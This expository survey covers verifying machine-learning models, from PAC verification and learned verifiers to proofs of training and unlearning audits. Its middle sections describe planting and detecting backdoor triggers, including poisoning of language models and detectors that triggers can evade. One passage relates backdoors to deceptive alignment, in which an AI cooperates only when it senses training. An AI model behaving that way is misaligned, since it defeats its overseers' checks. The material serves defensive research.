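Many training methods in common use, including stochastic gradient descent on neural networks, have no guarantee of coming close to the best function in a class. A customer may be satisfied with a model as good as a particular algorithm would have produced. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define verification against an algorithm $A$, with the requirement

$$L_D(h) \le \mathbb{E}[L_D(h_A)] + \epsilon,$$

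where $h_A$ is the output of $A$. The right-hand side is an average over runs because the result of any particular run depends on examples that the verifier never sees.

Their general protocol covers statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm queries the probabilities of events, such as "the input is above 500 and the label is 1", instead of examining individual examples, and receives answers that are correct to within a tolerance $\tau$. The verifier runs the algorithm. For each batch of queries, it breaks the events down into the smallest cells that the batch distinguishes, then passes the batch to the prover. The prover returns the probability of each cell, and the verifier checks these probabilities with an identity test before it continues. With $s$ cells per batch, the verifier needs on the order of $\sqrt s/\tau^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Answering the queries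 without the prover takes on the order of $s/\tau^2$ examples if the batch contains every combination of cells.

The definition has a loophole because it allows answers to be off by up to $\tau$. A contrived source of answers could hide the solution to the whole problem in the later digits of a single number. An algorithm could then ask one pointless question and read the solution from the answer, and no verifier could match it. Mutreja and Shafer avoid this by comparing the verifier with the algorithm's performance under nearly the worst answers the tolerance allows.

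The definition also applies to tasks other than classification. In one example, each data point is a random edge of an unknown network with $n$ nodes, and the task is to choose a small set of nodes that touches nearly every edge. A greedy algorithm goes through the edges in a fixed order and adds both ends of any edge its set does not yet touch. The resulting set is at most twice as large as the smallest possible one. If no node has more than a fixed number of edges, achieving this factor of two without help takes on the order of $n$ examples, but verification takes only about $\sqrt n$. On some networks, the greedy algorithm finds the smallest set, and the verifier must then come close to that, which a guarantee of "at most twice the optimum" would not require.

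### Certificates that anyone can check

Verification needs especially few examples when an analyst has asked many questions about the same data, each depending on earlier answers. Mutreja and Shafer note that answering $T$ such questions reliably takes on the order of $\sqrt T$ examples if the set of possible examples is large enough. Once the analyst has finished, the questions are fixed, and all the answers can be checked together on a fresh data set. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 21,881 examples are enough to check a million answers to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence.

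The journal version of their paper, published in July 2026, reports that Ngo and Kim independently found the results for this setting. Ngo and Kim also show how a prover can issue certificates of statistical validity that anyone can verify without interacting with the prover. In the protocols above, the prover often has to answer a particular verifier's questions. A certificate that any reader could check would be far more practical for a published scientific study.

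Also in July 2026, Bun and colleagues connected verification to the testers they use for distributional assumptions. These testers must reject whenever the average of some function in a fixed class differs noticeably from what it should be. Such testers yield protocols in which the verifier needs few examples. Conversely, verification protocols that also test an assumption about the inputs yield testers for a restricted family of distributions. Bun and colleagues call this a mild equivalence and use it to obtain new protocols for unions of intervals and for disjoint unions of boxes in several dimensions, under any distribution. The interval protocol makes the connection plausible, because an inaccuracy in the prover's summary matters there only if it changes the error of some union of intervals.

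### Verifiers that are themselves learned

Goldwasser, Mutreja, Gur, Bun and their co-authors prove theorems but report no implementations or experiments. Each of their verifiers is a program designed by hand for one particular class. Nobody knows how to write such a program for many claims people would like to check, such as whether a step-by-step argument in ordinary language is valid. An alternative is to train the verifier on examples of good and bad arguments.

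In *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Balcan, Blum and colleagues gave sample bounds for several versions of this task. The simplest version is ordinary PAC learning. Suppose one of a million candidate verifiers judges every solution correctly. By the finite-class bound, a candidate that fits 337 random labelled solutions has an error of at most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But this guarantee holds only for solutions from the same distribution. A dishonest prover can search for a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, even if such solutions are extremely rare in the training data.

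Soundness against every possible solution requires more information per example. If each training problem comes with a complete list of its correct solutions, the list determines the right verdict on any solution to that problem. We can call a candidate bad if it misjudges at least one solution on more than 5 per cent of problems. By the same calculation, 337 problems are enough to eliminate all bad candidates with 95 per cent confidence. A dishonest prover can then deceive the verifier on at most 5 per cent of problems, however long it searches. This works for problems with a few correct solutions, but most mathematical statements have far too many valid proofs to list.

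*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), by Hammond and Adam-Day, trains neural networks as prover and verifier and lets them exchange messages. It builds on the prover-verifier games that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. One experiment uses a toy version of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. In the classic interactive proof for this problem, the verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its node names and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful prover can always answer correctly if the graphs differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and the probability of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The other experiment uses language models to judge whether code is correct.

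These systems run, unlike the protocols with proofs, but the evidence for their soundness is much weaker. An experiment can show that a trained verifier resists the provers used in training and testing, but soundness requires it to resist every possible prover, including those nobody has trained yet.

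## Detecting hidden triggers in a model

PAC verification shows that a model is near-optimal on average, but the supplier can still choose where the remaining errors fall. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent filings. The model is right on 90 per cent of random filings. But for every fraudulent filing, some small change makes the model clear it, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". Only the supplier can work out the right change, which it sells to tax evaders. Random filings almost never contain the right change, so a holdout set doesn't reveal the scheme.

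An input that sets off such behaviour is called a trigger, and the alteration that causes it is called a backdoor. The copy of $h_{412}$ that wrongly outputs 0 on input 777 is a minimal example. A defender could check a model for backdoors before using it, but under cryptographic assumptions, some tampering can't be detected with realistic computing power. The defender could instead judge each input as it arrives.

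### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as a game about a number $\epsilon$ and a class of functions with two labels.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution $D$ over the inputs and a clean function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$, a random draw from $D$.
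3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and picks an altered function $f^*$ from the same class, which must satisfy
$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[f^*(x) \ne f(x)] \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*).$$
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from $D$, but their labels come from the function under suspicion. The defender then accepts or rejects the pair, and wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the tampered one. The defender also wins if the coin selects the tampered pair but $f^*$ breaks the rules in step 3. A class is $\epsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

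In a small class, the attacker often has no legal move. Suppose the thousand inputs are equally likely, $f$ is $h_{450}$, and $\epsilon = 0.02$. To change the answer at 430, the attacker must lower the threshold to 430, which changes 20 inputs, the most that $\epsilon$ permits. Changing the answer at 429 would change 21 inputs, one too many. The attacker can use only the triggers from 430 to 469, which make up 4 per cent of all inputs, so a defender who accepts everything wins 98 per cent of the time.

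### Why the trigger has to be random

Consider the functions that output 1 at exactly one of the thousand inputs, and suppose the attacker could choose the trigger. The attacker could pick $f$ at random, use the one input where $f$ outputs 1 as the trigger, and let $f^*$ output 1 at some other random input instead. The two functions differ at only two inputs, and at the trigger the attacker has removed an exception from the clean function instead of adding one. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a random single-point function and a random input, where the function almost always outputs 0. After a small correction for coincidences, the two cases are identical, so no defender can do better than guessing, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

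Under the actual rules, $f$ is fixed before the trigger is chosen at random, so $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 at the trigger, and the altered function must output 1 there. If inputs are equally likely, a defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 wins 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Relearning the function and comparing answers

With unlimited computing time, one defence works for every class of small VC dimension $d$. The defender labels random inputs with the received function, uses these examples to predict the label of the input in question, and rejects if the prediction differs from the function's output.

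If the function is clean, a good prediction agrees with it. If it has been tampered with, the examples still have the labels $f$ gives them unless one falls where $f$ and $f^*$ differ. If none does, a good prediction is $f(x^*)$, which differs from $f^*(x^*)$. This step requires the trigger to be random, because predictions from examples are reliable only on average over inputs, and an attacker who chose the trigger could pick an input where they fail.

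The number of examples must be large enough for accurate prediction but small enough that the sample usually misses the altered region. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that $m-1$ examples are enough to predict a new label with an error probability of at most $d/m$. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ just above $1/(5\epsilon)$, so that a sample touches the altered region at most one time in five. The defender repeats the prediction with many independent samples and takes a majority vote, so the samples that touch the region are very unlikely to decide the outcome. Voting may not remove ordinary prediction errors, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample. These errors limit the defender's guaranteed probability of winning to $1 - 3d/m$, which is more than $1 - 15d\epsilon$.

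For intervals, $d = 2$. If $\epsilon = 0.001$, each vote uses 200 examples, and the defender wins at least 97 per cent of the time. Two thousand votes are enough to make the contribution of contaminated samples negligible. Together they use 400,000 random inputs but need no human labelling.

The general theorem of Christiano and colleagues says that the highest achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(d\epsilon)\right),$$

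where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. Their proof gives $1 - 15d\epsilon$ as a lower limit and $1 - \tfrac12(d-1)\epsilon$ as an upper limit, neither of which falls below one half. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, the limits are as follows.

| Class | VC dimension | Best defender wins at least | Best defender wins at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Intervals | 2 | 0.970 | 0.9995 |
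| Lines in the plane | 3 | 0.955 | 0.999 |
| All functions on 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |

The last row shows why no defender can succeed when the VC dimension is large. If the class contains all functions, the attacker can pick $f$ at random and change its label only at the trigger. The new function and the trigger then have the same distribution as the clean pair, a random function and a random input. In a class with small $d$, the other labels largely determine the label at the trigger, so a function that differs from $f$ there and almost nowhere else is unusual.

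The network with one million 16-bit parameters has a VC dimension of at most 16 million. For that value, the theorem guarantees 95 per cent confidence only if the attacker changes the answers on fewer than about one in five billion inputs.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't require relearning. The defender draws one function $h$ at random from the class, with probability proportional to a prior weight times $e^{-m\,|h - f'|}$. Here $f'$ is the received function and $|h-f'|$ is the probability that $h$ and $f'$ disagree. The defender then compares $h$ and $f'$ on the input in question. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes the probability of drawing any particular $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\epsilon}$, so the attacker has little influence on the draw. With a suitable prior, the guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues consider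 this approach more promising in practice because a defender could approximate it by randomly varying the existing model's parameters.

### Defence in polynomial time

The predictor of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable if the defender can reach any confidence $1-\delta$ in time polynomial in the input length $n$ and $1/\delta$, provided $\epsilon$ is below the inverse of some polynomial in the same quantities. The bound on $\epsilon$ is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computing time fails when $\epsilon$ is large.

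Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote with an efficient learner as the predictor, setting the learner's error and failure probability to $\delta/12$ each. For $\delta = 0.05$, about 600 votes are enough.

The converse fails, because a class can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of $2^n$ functions on $n$-bit strings, with every value chosen by coin flip. Any two of these functions almost certainly differ on about half of the inputs, so under the uniform distribution the attacker has no legal alteration, and a defender who accepts everything wins. But no efficient learner can predict coin flips it hasn't seen. Christiano and colleagues extend the example by allowing each function one exceptional input, which is stated in its description. The attacker then always has a legal alteration, but the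 defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception. These classes are artificial, since evaluating their functions requires an exponentially large table or access to a shared source of random bits.

Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one input bit at each branching point and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns trees of polynomial size from uniformly random examples, but the defence needs only one evaluation of the tree. The defender counts the different bits checked on the way to the leaf and rejects if there are too many.

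Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon$ is just below $\delta^2/1000^2 = 2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. The defender rejects at 15 bits or more.

- A leaf that requires 15 bits receives at most $2^{-15}$ of the inputs. A thousand such leaves together receive about 3 per cent, so the defender rarely rejects a clean pair.
- Let the trigger reach a leaf after $a$ different bits in $f$ and after $b$ in $f^*$. Every input that agrees with the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so $f$ and $f^*$ differ on all of them. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, which cannot exceed $\epsilon$, so $a + b$ is at least 29.
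- Because the trigger is random, $a$ is almost always 14 or less. Then $b$ is at least 15, and the defender rejects.

This proof requires uniformly distributed inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. The defence may be hard to extend to other classes. They give a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a simple one on a single input. At every gate in the altered formula, each combination of incoming values occurs on at least one eighth of random inputs, so a check for unusual values at the gates would miss the trigger.

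For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Removing triggers without finding them

Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors replace a supplied model, without determining whether it has a backdoor, with one whose behaviour hardly depends on which accurate model the supplier delivered. Let $\tilde f$ be the supplied model, with an error of at most $\epsilon_0$. The defender can query $\tilde f$ and use fresh labelled examples from $D$. The method is secure if it returns a model with an error of at most $\epsilon_1$, and the distribution of the returned model is almost the same as a reference distribution that depends only on $D$. An attacker who chooses among all sufficiently accurate models then has practically no influence on the result. The method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

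The simplest case is a numerical prediction. Suppose the correct label of $x$ is $3x + 1$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the model is accurate except on a few inputs, where it can return anything. At $x = 0.2$ it returns 9. The defender ignores this answer and queries two random inputs, say 0.5 and 0.9, which give 2.5 and 3.7. The line through these points gives the correct value, 1.6, at $x = 0.2$. If the model is badly wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, both inputs in a random pair avoid these errors at least 90 per cent of the time, so the median of the predictions from many pairs is reliable.

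With $n$ coordinates, the two query points must lie on a line with the input in question, and each must by itself be a uniformly random input. Choosing the second point evenly along the line would violate the second condition. In a 100-dimensional ball, only $2^{-100}$ of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre, but points chosen evenly along a line from the centre to the edge would land there half the time. An attacker could corrupt that whole region without measurably reducing the model's accuracy.

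The method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function takes on the order of $n$ of them, and its number of queries doesn't grow with $n$. However, extrapolation magnifies small errors by a factor of up to $20n$. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 100 coordinates, the supplied model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. If noise in the true labels is benign, Goldwasser and colleagues use some labelled examples to reduce the growth of the error from order $n$ to order $n^{9/10}$ and remove any systematic bias. Polynomials of degree $k$ need only $k+1$ points on a line, but the magnification factor grows to the order of $(nk^2)^k$.

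For yes-or-no labels on uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, the method cleans the whole model at once. It assumes the labels are close to a function whose non-zero Fourier coefficients all have size at least $\tau$. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the supplied model to find which coefficients are large. Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list, whatever the attacker did. The defender then estimates these coefficients from fresh labelled examples, so their values don't come from the supplied model.

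This covers decision trees of depth at most $\log_2 n$. Cleaning a model takes polynomial time, while learning such functions from random examples is conjectured to take longer. But the supplied model must be very accurate. For $n = 100$, $\tau$ is 0.02, and the model must err on at most $(\tau/12)^2$ of the inputs, or about three in a million. Confirming that takes roughly a million labelled tests with no errors.

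The method cannot work for every labelling. If the labels have no pattern, the model's answer at one input gives no information about its answer at any other input, so queries help no more than random examples.

| | Trigger game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | The attacker picks it | The attacker cannot influence it |
| Input in question | Random | The attacker may pick it |
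| Access to the model | Full description | Answers to queries |
| Correct labels | None | Fresh examples for some methods |
| Label noise | None | Allowed |
| Goal | Detect whether the answer differs from the clean one | Give an answer that the attacker can hardly influence |

In this setting, the attacker can choose the input, despite the single-point example, because the defender no longer has to recover the clean answer at that input. Cleaning the model may erase an exception that the true labels have at a single input.

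### Triggers planted through the training data

An attacker who cannot edit a model may still be able to add examples to its training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a writing style, so that the attacker can always produce new ones. If training on the poisoned examples makes the model respond to triggers and nothing else, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a detector with the same guarantee. For example, if the attack misses at most 2 per cent of triggers and responds wrongly to at most 1 per cent of other inputs, the detector's error rates have the same limits. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

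Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The success of the attack and of the reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. In a separate test on rules of varying complexity, the attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples if the defender's labels were exact. The defender needed more examples when the labels came from an existing method for finding triggers, and the increase was larger for more complex rules.

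The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative triggers and knows that they are triggers. The defender might find them by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating an incident. The theorem does not show how to detect or remove a backdoor without such triggers, and it does not cover an attacker who changes the weights directly.

### How well the game fits trained networks

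A defender in the game can draw any number of inputs from $D$. For a language model, $D$ would be the distribution of all prompts that users will send, which past prompts only roughly approximate. The random trigger is a more serious problem, because a real attacker can choose a phrase that practically never occurs in ordinary prompts. Relearning the model from ordinary prompts guarantees nothing about its behavior on that phrase.

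The game also concerns one trigger at a time, although $f^*$ may differ from $f$ elsewhere. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also elicited harmful responses from tampered language models, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. A search therefore has more triggers to find. However, the tampering also changed more of the model's behaviour than the attacker needed, and the game's guarantee weakens as $\epsilon$ grows.

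A company that runs a model itself can realistically have access to the weights, but a customer who uses it over the internet cannot. Relearning requires only the model's answers, whereas mechanistic defences require access to its internal structure.

Another difference is how often triggers occur. In the game, half of all cases involve a trigger. The interval defender above may reject up to about 2 per cent of clean inputs, so if one input in a million were a trigger, it could raise about 20,000 false alarms for each trigger.

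Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. In deceptive alignment, no attacker has to make the behaviour work for a random trigger. Relearning is also a less convincing defence, because a similar training process would have produced the behaviour in the first place. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences and about defenders who can examine the whole training process.

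*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some tasks, computing after seeing the input is strictly stronger than publishing any fixed model. The result concerns a neighbouring problem, attacks on untampered models, but it also favours defences that act when the input arrives.

### Measured detection rates

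Researchers report much higher detection rates for language models than these theorems could guarantee, but they tested on backdoors they had planted themselves. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that examine inputs as they arrive. All methods scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. On a trigger that depended on context, two older detectors based on the network's internal activations performed close to chance, while the paper's own method, which does not rely on activation patterns, was nearly perfect. This method also detected a backdoor built to evade activation-based detectors, and it scored 0.987 to 0.992 on the simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B.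 Even a score of 0.99 does not determine the number of false alarms, which depends on the alarm threshold the user sets.

Other methods examine the model before use. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a score from the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights and flags the model if its score exceeds the highest among a set of clean models. The method flagged every backdoor in the paper, but also two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual step size. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms and kept all the detections. With only six clean models tested, however, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent (95 per cent upper confidence bound). For one model family, the alarm threshold came from a single clean model.

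Finding the trigger itself is harder. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner generates text from a suspect model, which may reproduce memorised poisoned examples, and looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but it has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was a prompt showing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

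A detector that recognises a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. It used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that separate a model's activations into features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features from the main channel that carries information between layers suppressed the language switch.

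## Checking which data set produced a model

A buyer who knew which data set and procedure produced a model could look for poisoned examples directly. The supplier can name a data set, but the buyer cannot confirm it by working backwards from the model, because many data sets produce the same model.

For example, the smallest-threshold rule outputs $h_{412}$ for about $6 \times 10^{15}$ lists of six examples. A buyer who knows that the supplier used this rule can infer that the data contained $(411, 0)$, but learns very little about the other five examples.

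The model doesn't show whether the supplier left an example out, either. Suppose the person who contributed $(902, 1)$ to the six examples in the first section asks the supplier to remove it. Retraining on the other five gives $h_{412}$ again, so the supplier would deliver the same model whether or not it retrained. Removing $(411, 0)$ would change the model to $h_{306}$, but only if the data contain no second copy of that example. With a million evenly distributed examples, each input occurs about a thousand times, and no single removal changes the model.

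### Removing an example on request

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. Machine unlearning is the attempt to apply this right to trained models. Exact unlearning retrains the model without that person's data. Approximate unlearning takes less computation because it adjusts the existing weights until they are close to what retraining might have given.

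Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that closeness of the weights cannot define unlearning. If training can reach the same weights with and without an example, the same model would count as having both unlearned it and not unlearned it. They also consider a supplier who hands over a log of the examples used in each training step and the resulting weights. An auditor can repeat any step and check that the result is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the logged weights.

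Thudi and colleagues prove that such a log is not enough for stochastic gradient descent. For every $\epsilon$ above zero, almost every data set is part of a larger one, and the larger one has a substitute that shares no examples with it. Any log of training on the larger set would still pass if it listed examples from the substitute instead. The theorem assumes that examples are independent draws from a distribution in which no single example has positive probability. It also assumes that the trainer can draw any number of examples and choose how many to average in each step. Averages over very large groups are nearly the same whichever examples the groups contain, so the logged weights reveal little about which examples were used.

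Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be a property of the algorithm, not of its output. They compare it to differential privacy, which is also a property of an algorithm. An auditor can check a supplier's claim to have run a particular algorithm if that algorithm allows outside scrutiny.

Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, turn this into a two-phase definition. The supplier first proves that the model in service learned from the example. After a deletion request, it proves that a correct removal process produced the new model. It must also show that later predictions come from the new model, because it could otherwise delete the example from a spare copy and keep the original in service. Their implementation runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, which signs a statement about the code it has executed. Users must therefore trust the manufacturer,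 and the design does not address attacks that steal the processor's secret keys.

### How rare the substitutes are

A later analysis is more optimistic about detecting false claims. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, consider all examples that would change the weights in nearly the same way as a given example, to within $\epsilon$. Under mild regularity conditions on the loss, the volume of this set shrinks in proportion to

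$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

or faster. Here $d$ is the number of coordinates of an example, and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the example hardly affects the training step. For $d = 22$, $r = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the expression is $10^{-20}$. If the data distribution is also non-degenerate, a random draw almost never produces such an example. Dixit and colleagues infer that substitute data would have to be unusual, so statistical tests could flag them.

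The two results are compatible because a large number of lists can still be a tiny share of all lists. The $6 \times 10^{15}$ lists above are only about one in 10,700 of all lists of six. The two results also use different limits. Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the number of examples per step grow, while Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink.

A small volume makes an accidental match unlikely, but a dishonest supplier does not draw examples at random. The proposed statistical tests also require an auditor who can see the data and knows what natural data look like. The assumption of a non-degenerate distribution probably fails for data with many exact repeats, such as text that websites copy from each other.

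### Checking by re-running

The most direct way to audit a training process is to repeat it. This requires a record of everything that affects the result: the examples and the order in which the program used them, the starting weights, the seed, the code with all its settings, and the hardware.

The hardware matters because computers round after nearly every operation. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 1000.4 and rounds to 1000, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds to 1001. Processors add many numbers in parallel, and different processor models group them differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore distinguishes a run that is repeatable on its own machine from one that gives the same bits on any hardware. The project provides a program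 that lets anyone use NVIDIA graphics processors, ordinary computer processors or Apple chips to audit any step of its language model's pretraining.

There are several ways to deal with rounding:

- *Verde* (2025) fixes the order of the operations, so that all machines round in the same way.
- *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) computes in higher precision and records rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. *Verde* objects that errors are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.
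- *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA processors bit for bit on an ordinary processor, provided that the auditor knows which model the supplier used.
- *TAO* (2025) accepts small differences, with a separate limit for each type of operation.

With a tolerance, a successful check shows only that the recorded step is plausible. *Hawkeye* warns that a malicious supplier might exploit the permitted differences to make harmful changes. Exact matching permits no differences, so Thudi and colleagues' theorem, which requires a tolerance above zero, does not apply. However, different data sets can still produce the same model. An exact re-run on the five remaining examples proves that the rule returns $h_{412}$ without $(902, 1)$, but not that this run produced the supplier's copy.

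Repeating the whole training run takes as much computation as the original, so an auditor may want to check only some steps. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, ten of them used a particular example, and the supplier falsified the log for those ten. Even if re-running a falsified step always exposes it, an auditor who picks 300 steps at random has only a 3 per cent chance of finding one. The auditor would have to re-run about 26,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the run, to have a 95 per cent chance.

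The supplier must also be unable to rewrite the log afterwards. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the supplier publishes commitments to the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the data at each step. A commitment is a short fingerprint that ties the supplier to one version of a large piece of data. Auditors can later use the commitments to check any fragment of the training data.

### Getting the same model from different data

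Re-running uses the same data twice. A replicable procedure returns the same model even when the data are different. Formally, it has to satisfy, for every distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_{S, S', \xi}[A(S; \xi) = A(S'; \xi)] \ge 1 - \rho,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent data sets of $m$ examples and both runs share the seed $\xi$. This asks for much more than stability, which only limits the effect of removing one example on the loss. If the seed is public, an auditor can collect fresh data, run the procedure and expect to get the supplier's exact model. A match supports the supplier's claim about the procedure and the distribution. It gives no information about the particular data set, because nearly every data set leads to that model.

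We can make the smallest-threshold rule replicable by rounding when inputs are evenly distributed from 1 to 1,000. The seed sets the random starting point of a grid of thresholds 100 apart, and the procedure rounds its threshold up to the next grid line. With 200 examples and the target $h_{450}$, the thresholds from two data sets differ by about 5 on average. A grid line falls between them about 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise both runs return the same model. Rounding can raise the model's error to about 10 per cent.

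This works because we know how much probability lies between two grid lines. On an infinite domain, such as the whole numbers, for any grid fixed in advance there is a distribution that puts nearly all its probability between two of the lines. The procedure could estimate the right spacing from the data, but the two data sets would give different estimates, which would also need rounding.

No procedure that returns a threshold from a fixed number of examples, however large, can be both accurate and replicable for every distribution on an infinite domain. The proof uses Ramsey's theorem to find an infinite set of inputs on which the procedure's output depends, to any desired approximation, only on the order of the inputs. Further inputs from this set divide the stretch between two neighbouring examples into several gaps. Since only the order matters, the threshold must be about as likely to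 fall in any one gap as in the whole stretch. The probabilities of the gaps add up to that of the stretch, so all of these probabilities must be close to zero.

The threshold therefore almost always lies right beside an example, because a threshold beyond all the examples would be inaccurate when both labels are common. If $D$ is spread over a huge number of these inputs, a second data set almost never contains the same example, so the second run almost always returns a different threshold. A longer argument extends the result to improper procedures. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 and are therefore learnable, so learnability does not imply replicability.

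### Cryptographic proofs of training

Re-running the training requires access to the data, which a supplier may want to keep private. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the supplier publishes commitments to the data set and the model, then proves that the training program, run on the committed data, returns the committed model. *ZKBoost* (2026) builds such proofs for a method based on decision trees. It requires that an honest supplier can always produce a valid proof, that only a supplier who knows suitable data and a suitable model can produce one, and that the proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

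Most of the work in training a network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol verifies such sums. The prover claims that

$$\sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^n} f(b) = v$$

for a polynomial $f$ in $n$ variables, computed modulo a large prime. It first sends a polynomial $g$ in one variable, which should equal the sum over all the other variables. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = v$, picks a random number $r$, and asks the prover to show that $g(r)$ is the sum that remains when the first variable is $r$. After $n$ rounds the verifier only needs the value of $f$ at one random point, which the prover can supply from its commitments. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. A false claim requires a false polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a lie almost certainly fails at some random $r$.

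Proving that a model was trained on a given data set takes far more work than verifying the proof. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. Their proof takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however many steps it covers. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images, or 3,125 steps, would take about 33 days. By comparison, *Optimistic Verifiable Training* reports 6 seconds per step for its re-running method on a similar task.

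*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies these proofs to a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Proving one step of this system takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, according to a survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one step allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, because the proof must account for every intermediate value.

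In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proofs of every step impractical for large language models with current techniques. In their scheme, the supplier commits to the weights, an auditor then picks test texts, and the supplier proves the model's loss on them. This measures the finished model but doesn't establish which data produced it.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time |
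|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One full training step | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Loss on 512 tokens, no training | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures can't be compared directly, because hardware and security levels differ. The last figure is the sum of separate benchmarks of the main operations. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take almost three days.

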